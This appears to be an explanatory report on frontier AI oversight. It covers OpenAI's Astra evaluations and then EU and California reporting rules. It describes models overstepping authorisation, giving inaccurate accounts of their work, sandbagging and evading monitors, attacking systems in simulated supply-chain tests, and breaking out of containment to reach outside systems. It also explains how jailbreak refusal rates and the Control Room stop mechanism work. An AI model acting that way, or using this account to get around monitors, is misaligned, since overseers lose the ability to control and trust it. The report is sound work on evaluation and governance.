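Limiting monitoring in this way requires an accurate capability finding. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. If staff underestimate a model, they may not apply the safeguard that would have revealed the mistake.

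OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. Only a small group of testers had access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

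### What the capability tests showed

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write code (an exploit) that takes advantage of a known flaw in software (a vulnerability). Because the score is perfect, the test can't show the upper limit of Astra's ability, and some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet, which ExploitBench doesn't test.

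OpenAI was concerned about leaked answers, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than Sol, while producing far less text. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra was less likely to have seen the answers. But a test of 20 flaws in one program is weak evidence of how Astra would do against a bank's payment system or a power station.

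During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The discovery was unexpected because OpenAI had set out to measure exploit-writing. It is more directly relevant to the Critical threshold than the benchmark score is.

The strongest evidence came from expert-led assessments in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that began when someone opened a web file and ended with Astra running commands on the computer outside the browser's protections. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

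The finding still required judgment. One route to Critical requires a model to work against "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, but the detailed examples come from a browser and an operating system, so someone had to judge that these successes would carry over to other systems. When OpenAI explained the finding, it also described Astra as working without a person "guiding each step", which is slightly weaker than no human intervention.

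OpenAI was right to be cautious in that judgement. If it had wrongly classified Astra as High, it could have released a much more dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

### What the safeguard tests showed

OpenAI gave Astra and Sol a set of cyber requests that used jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%, which is a large improvement in the model's own training. The test does not measure the whole system, since OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, account monitoring and access limits.

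An attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards might block the answer or ban the account. But a reviewer cannot work out from the 91.5% figure how many hours a skilled attacker would need to get a complete, useful exploit. Each success against Astra would also be worth more to the attacker than a success against Sol.

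OpenAI reported further testing by internal and external red-teamers, and it checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. At the time of the Critical designation, a new round of attacks was still under way. Two days later, OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had completed new rounds of automated red-teaming. A reviewer should ask what those rounds found and whether staff had time to fix it.

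The other headline result concerned misalignment. OpenAI tested whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face, and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that show whether a model will cheat. Sol tried to compromise the security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

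OpenAI ran these tests in a simulation, with safeguards that observed the models without stopping them. The result is therefore some evidence about Astra's own behaviour, but the 56% figure does not measure how often Sol attacks systems in ordinary use.

How much a finding of zero attempts shows depends on the number of tests. Even with no attempts in 50 tests, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. A good result on one kind of temptation also does not show that Astra would resist others. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and had focused its alignment training on respecting restrictions and staying within authorised limits.

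Astra might also have recognised that it was in a test. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from December, OpenAI has since warned that fixed tests cover only known risks and selected environments, and that models may adapt to signs of a test. This may also make a model look less safe than it is. In OpenAI research described in the same report, models that reasoned more about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The honeypot result could therefore be too favourable or too harsh, and more tests of the same kind would not show which.

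In a much larger trial based on more ordinary work, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks for Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance given the number of tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitors used that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

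OpenAI disclosed a more direct problem with the monitors. When testers asked Astra to evade them, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected, and it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. That caveat is fair, but the results still make the monitors weaker evidence of safety, because the monitors are a backup meant to work when the model's training has failed.

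### The UK government's tests

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported a result that looks almost opposite to OpenAI's. It ran simulations in which a model could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack by tampering with software that other people then install. Astra was more likely to carry out the attack than Sol or the older GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

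| | OpenAI's honeypot tests | AISI's supply-chain tests |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A simulation of a benchmark with very hard exploit tasks | A full simulation with no real targets |
| Safeguards | Observing only | OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off |
| What the testers counted | Attempts to compromise surrounding systems | Completed attacks, which nobody had requested, on targets outside the task |
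| Astra | 0% | 29.2%, for a pre-release version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |

Both results could be accurate. OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models tried a supply-chain attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts and Sol in about one-sixth, their rates of completed attacks would be close to AISI's, even though Astra was no more willing to attack. A reviewer would need the number of attempts and successes to separate skill from willingness.

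Greater skill does not make the result harmless, because an equally willing but more capable model will do more damage to the systems it attacks. AISI's findings also count against a broad reading of OpenAI's claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. That claim may be true in the situations OpenAI tested, but in AISI's simulation Astra left its scope in more than a quarter of runs.

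AISI's 29.2% rate is also not an estimate for customers, because they use the released version with its classifiers on, and most of them give it work that offers no opportunity for a supply-chain attack. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra with tools and can stop a suspicious task. The rate is better evidence of how much safety depends on these protections than of how often they fail.

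### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The framework's example safeguards and list of security controls are for High models only.

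OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Axios reported in August that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, but the rule for a Critical model calls for a halt. Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends partly on when Astra became Critical. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Astra would have counted as Critical once staff could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI would have had to halt from 7 August. OpenAI has no such rule. For models it forecasts will reach Critical, its framework calls for additional safeguards during development but not a halt, and the partial pause is consistent with that.

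By the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it had introduced stricter requirements, so it could argue that it had specified a Critical standard and no longer needed to halt. The OpenAI post of 1 September sets out requirements in words. The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

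These requirements are useful, but they do not set a threshold that the safeguards must meet. OpenAI's standard for release was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same wording that version 2 uses for High models. The company may have an exact standard for Critical models in its internal documents, but outsiders cannot tell from the public explanation what refusal rate, or what level of success by red-teamers, would have stopped the launch.

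OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the halting rule, partly because the rule is vague. It had expected to update the framework before releasing Astra, but did not. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was in progress. Sixteen days later, the company released Astra under the existing version.

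OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November. The *Frontier Governance Framework* came out before OpenAI promised the rewrite, so it cannot be the promised document. To know the current rules, a reviewer therefore has to combine version 2 with a series of later blog posts.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to do harder tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less help from people. In tests, it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

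Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities, which Mint reported as a choice between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and making sure that it did not take unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying other approaches after a failure is more useful, but it may try one that the user never allowed.

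OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is good evidence that it will give up a launch for safety reasons. However, its stated reasons concern the model's behaviour, while the thresholds in version 2 concern capabilities. OpenAI has not published how honest or obedient a model must be for release, so outsiders can't predict its next decision from knowing that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6 Astra passed.

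OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain said the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. A reviewer of the next version should check whether it behaves better in situations the new training did not cover, because training against known failures can improve scores on those failures without fixing the cause.

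### Reviews during training, internal use and release

On 20 September, a different model, which was for internal research and should have been offline, exploited a flaw in how the system looked up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, within OpenAI's 30-minute target. Staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert, although the August procedure gave them 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false.

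OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation during training. It grouped its early guidelines under technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

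By November, OpenAI had made some of this a condition of running a job. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The control works as follows:

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from a central system called Control Room.
2. The job sends that number whenever it needs output from a model.
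3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor calls for a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the model produces no more output for it.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds, because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers change their own code too often for a safety measure there to be reliable.

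The 35-second figure covers only the time between the instruction to stop and the stop itself. In September, most of the delay between the alert and the end of the run came before that instruction. OpenAI has also shortened this earlier stage in at least one case: work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop would have suited the September incident well, but it will help less with harmful actions that look like normal work, because someone still has to decide whether the alert is real.

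On 18 November, OpenAI described three stages for its models and said that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring, because staff are less certain of the model's alignment |
| Internal use | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and infrastructure | Alignment, controls on the whole system and real-time monitoring |
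| Release | The tools and data that customers give it | Alignment and system controls, with monitoring in most settings |

These reviews fill a gap in version 2, which required some safeguards before release but went into detail mainly about deployment. OpenAI had also begun blocking internal use of Astra-class models until they passed an alignment evaluation.

The new procedure is less clear about who has to agree. OpenAI says its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under version 2, the group had to assess every deployment the framework covered. If the group sees only some of the new reviews, the research teams that want to continue a run could have a large say in whether its safety case is good enough. OpenAI could settle this in the rewritten framework by naming who approves the safety case and who can stop the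 work at each stage.

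## Reporting to the European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to show the AI Office how they comply with it. Developers can change their own release procedures at any time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have, but they cannot change this requirement. Most have agreed to show compliance by filing a Model Report for each model. Their staff can take much of the evidence from a capability report and a safeguards report, but they will also need material that neither contains.

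### From the AI Act to the Model Report

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market, according to EUbusiness.

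The Act does not specify what staff should write down. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's duties into detailed commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. A company that signs may still be in breach of the Act, because following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Most relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

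The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. The AI Office would then receive many reports on models that are far behind the frontier.

The code requires two documents. The Safety and Security Framework is a standing policy for the whole company, and the Model Report shows how the company applied that policy to a particular model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a Safety and Security Framework. In its Framework, a company describes its risk tiers, the protections it needs at each tier, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The Framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;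 large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

The company also has to name who oversees, manages and monitors these risks, and who checks that the process works. It can satisfy the code by giving the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, though this is not the only way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this part, which it says needs more clarification than the code's other rules on responsibility.

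Each risk tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. OpenAI's top tier for cyber risk closely matches Critical, so if Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI needs to define another one above it.

### What goes into a Model Report

Under Measure 7.1 of the code, the developer starts by describing the model's design and training, its abilities and tendencies, the versions on offer, and how people use it, including to build or supervise other models. The developer must also give the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user types anything). A capability report usually covers the model's abilities but not its intended behaviour. The AI Office needs to know the intended behaviour to tell a failure from a design choice. If a model helps a stranger find flaws in a bank's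 software, for example, the office can check whether the developer meant it to refuse.

Measure 7.2, on the reasons for proceeding, connects the two company reports. The developer must justify in detail its judgment that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case testers underestimated the model, attackers bypass the protections, or the model's abilities improve later. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

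The same measure requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report was weak on this point. A developer might usefully state that its justification fails if a public jailbreak keeps working for more than a week.

Most of the evidence goes under Measure 7.3. The developer reports all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, how testers ran and scored the evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance. It must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when protections are in place. This comparison is central to a safety case, but the code lets developers give their estimates in words, so a developer can call a risk "moderate" without stating a probability.

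For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. Five samples are enough to reveal a gross fault, such as a model that refuses nearly every question, but they can easily miss a smaller one. If a software error spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time, and the office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when a negative finding is important.

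The developer then describes each safeguard, why it is strong enough and where it falls short. For security, it must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, among them senior staff and models that try to copy their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded many insiders, so a security claim written to that standard would not be enough on its own for a Model Report.

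Under Measure 7.3, the developer also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and which new protections it intends to add. Neither company report has to include such a plan.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The code normally requires outside evaluation as well as the developer's own. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without outside evaluation, but it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

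Outside evaluators also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, but METR had ten with Opus 5.5. The AI Office could reasonably ask why, though the shorter period doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and Anthropic may also have used other evaluators.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. This requirement should limit chains of comparisons like the one behind Anthropic's finding on novel weapons for Opus 5.5.

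Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change how everyone manages these risks, such as a far more efficient model design or written reasoning that people can no longer follow easily. OpenAI's finding that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor may belong under this measure, because it affects how well monitors work.

| Part of the Model Report | Material in a capability report | Material in a safeguards report | What staff still have to add |
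|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Abilities; versions tested | Protections on each version | Design and training; intended behaviour; system prompt; expected uses |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Uncertainty in the test results | Residual risk | Safety margin; conditions that would undo the justification; account of the decision |
| 7.3 Risks and protections | Test results; elicitation; human baselines | Safeguards and their limits; security | Random samples; any of the four dangers that the company's own policy omits; six-month plans |
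| 7.4 External reports | Outside tests of ability | Outside red-teaming and security reviews | Why the developer chose these evaluators, or had none |
| 7.5 Wider changes | New methods that raise ability | Anything that makes monitoring harder | What the change means for managing risk more widely |

### Deadlines, updates and publication

The AI Office must have the Model Report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs to include only the reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in systemic risk. The office might therefore receive the developer's reasons on release day but the test results behind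 them up to three weeks later.

After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously weakened the report's justification. This could be a serious incident, a new tool, better test methods, or one of the conditions the developer listed in advance. The code gives developers "a reasonable amount of time" to make most of these updates. But if the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due out in less than a month.

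Anthropic's regular Risk Reports would satisfy the six-month rule, but the rule for new releases still requires a Model Report for any model the company launches between those reports. Anthropic could cover several models in one Model Report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. This might suit Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's case for that model depends heavily on Mythos 5.1.

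The public has no right to the full report, so journalists and researchers, for instance, will probably never see the random samples in it. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary. A published Model Report summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the protections at a high level, and the developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A detailed system card could serve as the summary.

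### Why filing is not a licence

Filing a Model Report notifies the AI Office of a release. The developer can launch without the office's approval of the report, and the office may receive it on launch day. A lack of response does not mean the office found the evidence convincing.

Signatories to the code of practice promise to deploy a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they choose the criteria, assess the evidence and make the decision themselves. Filing a report still puts their reasoning on record. If a developer wrote that it would close public jailbreaks within three days and then took three weeks, the AI Office could point to the difference.

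### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office. It still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how to improve their practices. When those fail, it can take stronger measures:

- **Request information.** Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can ask for the documents that the law requires, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance.
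- **Evaluate the model.** It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
- **Order changes.** It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- **Impose fines.** Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

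The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with an annual turnover above €500 million. A developer that takes in €20 billion a year could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The European Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This power is valuable because a developer that could see the test questions might train its next model on them.

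When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert held with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could count against some of the most experienced testers, who often get their experience by working with developers.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest these rules come to a government veto. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. A high capability score alone would probably not be enough, because developing a dangerous model is not in itself a breach. A Model Report with no evidence for the main safeguard would give the Commission a much stronger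 case.

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed.

The AI Office can also get information from sources other than developers. Companies that build products on a model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI companies, which an employee could use to tell the office directly that a Model Report left out a failed test.

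The AI Office needs enough qualified staff to use these powers. When the code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff and to hire faster. They pointed to the UK's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce but had recruited leading experts by approaching them directly and paying far more than governments usually do.

### The first requests for information

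The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while the legal analysis site Mondaq gives 29 August. The letters almost certainly went out on the earlier date, since Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and dealt with the process directly. The later date, a Saturday, fits the public announcement. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, posted on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests.

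One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, probably mistaking the combined total for the copyright figure. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that Chinese companies had received requests too.

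The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said evaluators needed a high level of expertise and enough time because the models had become harder to assess. This suggests the office sees outside evaluation as a weak point in what it has received so far.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the recipients had to answer them. Mondaq explains that companies may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system (a product built on a model) for which the AI Office has exclusive responsibility. These requests went to model providers, who come under Article 91 and can be fined for ignoring a request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

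As of early December, neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the replies or any finding based on them. It is therefore too early to say whether the AI Office can get better evidence than developers publish by choice.

In the interview that Rhein-Zeitung reports, Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code, however, allows a developer to release a model with dangerous capabilities if the developer finds that the protections make the risk acceptable, which is how OpenAI justified releasing Astra. To apply Virkkunen's stricter view, the Commission would have to show that the protections were inadequate, which would require the evidence behind the safeguards report.

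### Models that are not on the market

The requests came after models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, including Hugging Face's. A Commission spokesman said officials were in close contact with both companies about the incidents, but gave no details. It is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model that a company has only tested or used internally.

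The narrow reading starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under this reading, a developer could train a dangerous model and test it for months without any duties under Article 55. Under Recital 97, the duties should also not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

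On the broader reading, the duties begin during development. The Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act applied only from launch. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The power to keep a model off the market also suggests that a developer can breach the Act before launch.

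The code supports the broader reading more clearly than the Act does. Its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. Under the code, use includes the company's own use of the model. The code also covers serious incidents at every stage of the model's life. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, including cases where a model copies out its own weights.

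However, a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so if a signatory ignored its commitments about an unreleased model, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act before it could impose a fine. The Model Report is also not due until the model is placed on the market, so a model that the company only uses internally may never have one, however widely it is used.

The gap is smaller if the unreleased model is a version of one already on sale. The code generally treats the versions that together create a systemic risk as one model, including the most advanced version and those with few safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, might therefore count as a version of GPT-6 Astra. That argument would be harder to make for an entirely new model that a company kept for its own research.

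I think the broader reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a model can attack other companies' systems even if no one can buy access to it. But the exclusion for research and development is explicit, and a company facing a large fine would rely on it. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, developers would be wise to keep test results and incident records from the start of training. If they later release the model, they will have to describe in the Model Report how they developed and used it, and staff cannot reliably reconstruct an incident without logs.

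## Reporting to governments in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so a developer's binding duties to report on frontier models come from the states. California acted first with SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, a developer publishes a summary and sends the state only a few documents about internal use and serious incidents, whereas a developer that follows the EU's code gives the AI Office a full Model Report.

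### What developers must publish under SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass 10^26 by training an older model further.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report contains almost no information about the model's dangers. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions.

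Large developers are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. They can put all this in a system card.

| Duty under SB 53 | Material in a capability report | Material in a safeguards report |
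|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | None | Limits on access and use |
| Risk assessments and their results | What the model can do; whether it has reached a threshold | Residual risk |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Outside tests of ability | Outside red-teaming and security reviews |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Tests that the framework requires | Safeguards that the framework requires |
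| Summaries on internal use, sent to the state | The model's ability to act alone or evade oversight | Monitoring and containment inside the company |

The Act does not specify how detailed the summaries must be or what level of risk would rule out a release. It also does not require outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The summaries cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

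The wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition because people are overseeing the model. A thorough capability report would cover this danger, but the developer could argue that its transparency report does not have to.

In one respect, though, the Act is stricter than OpenAI's own policy. Developers can disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. They cannot use this exception just because a rival's model gives the same answers, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes rivals' models into account when it judges risk.

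### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later obtain the missing passage. This rule would not clearly require a company to keep records of a failed test that staff never put in the document, because that omission is not a redaction.

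The ban on misleading statements may help with such omissions. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Suppose a system card reports that monitors caught 95% of simulated attacks but leaves out a later test in which they caught 40%. The 95% figure would be true, but the attorney general could argue that it was misleading to report it alone. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

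The attorney general is most likely to hear about the missing test from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for telling the attorney general about a violation if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many of the people who write the two reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

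A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the $20 billion company would be about 600 times as high. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance under the Act, though employees can sue over retaliation.

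### Models that stay inside the company

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The developer therefore needs no transparency report for a model that only its staff and outside testers use.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The office must limit access to employees who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The misalignment part of a safeguards report would supply most of each summary's content.

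Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule in the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. No rule applied because the Act counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, and other harm only if it is catastrophic.

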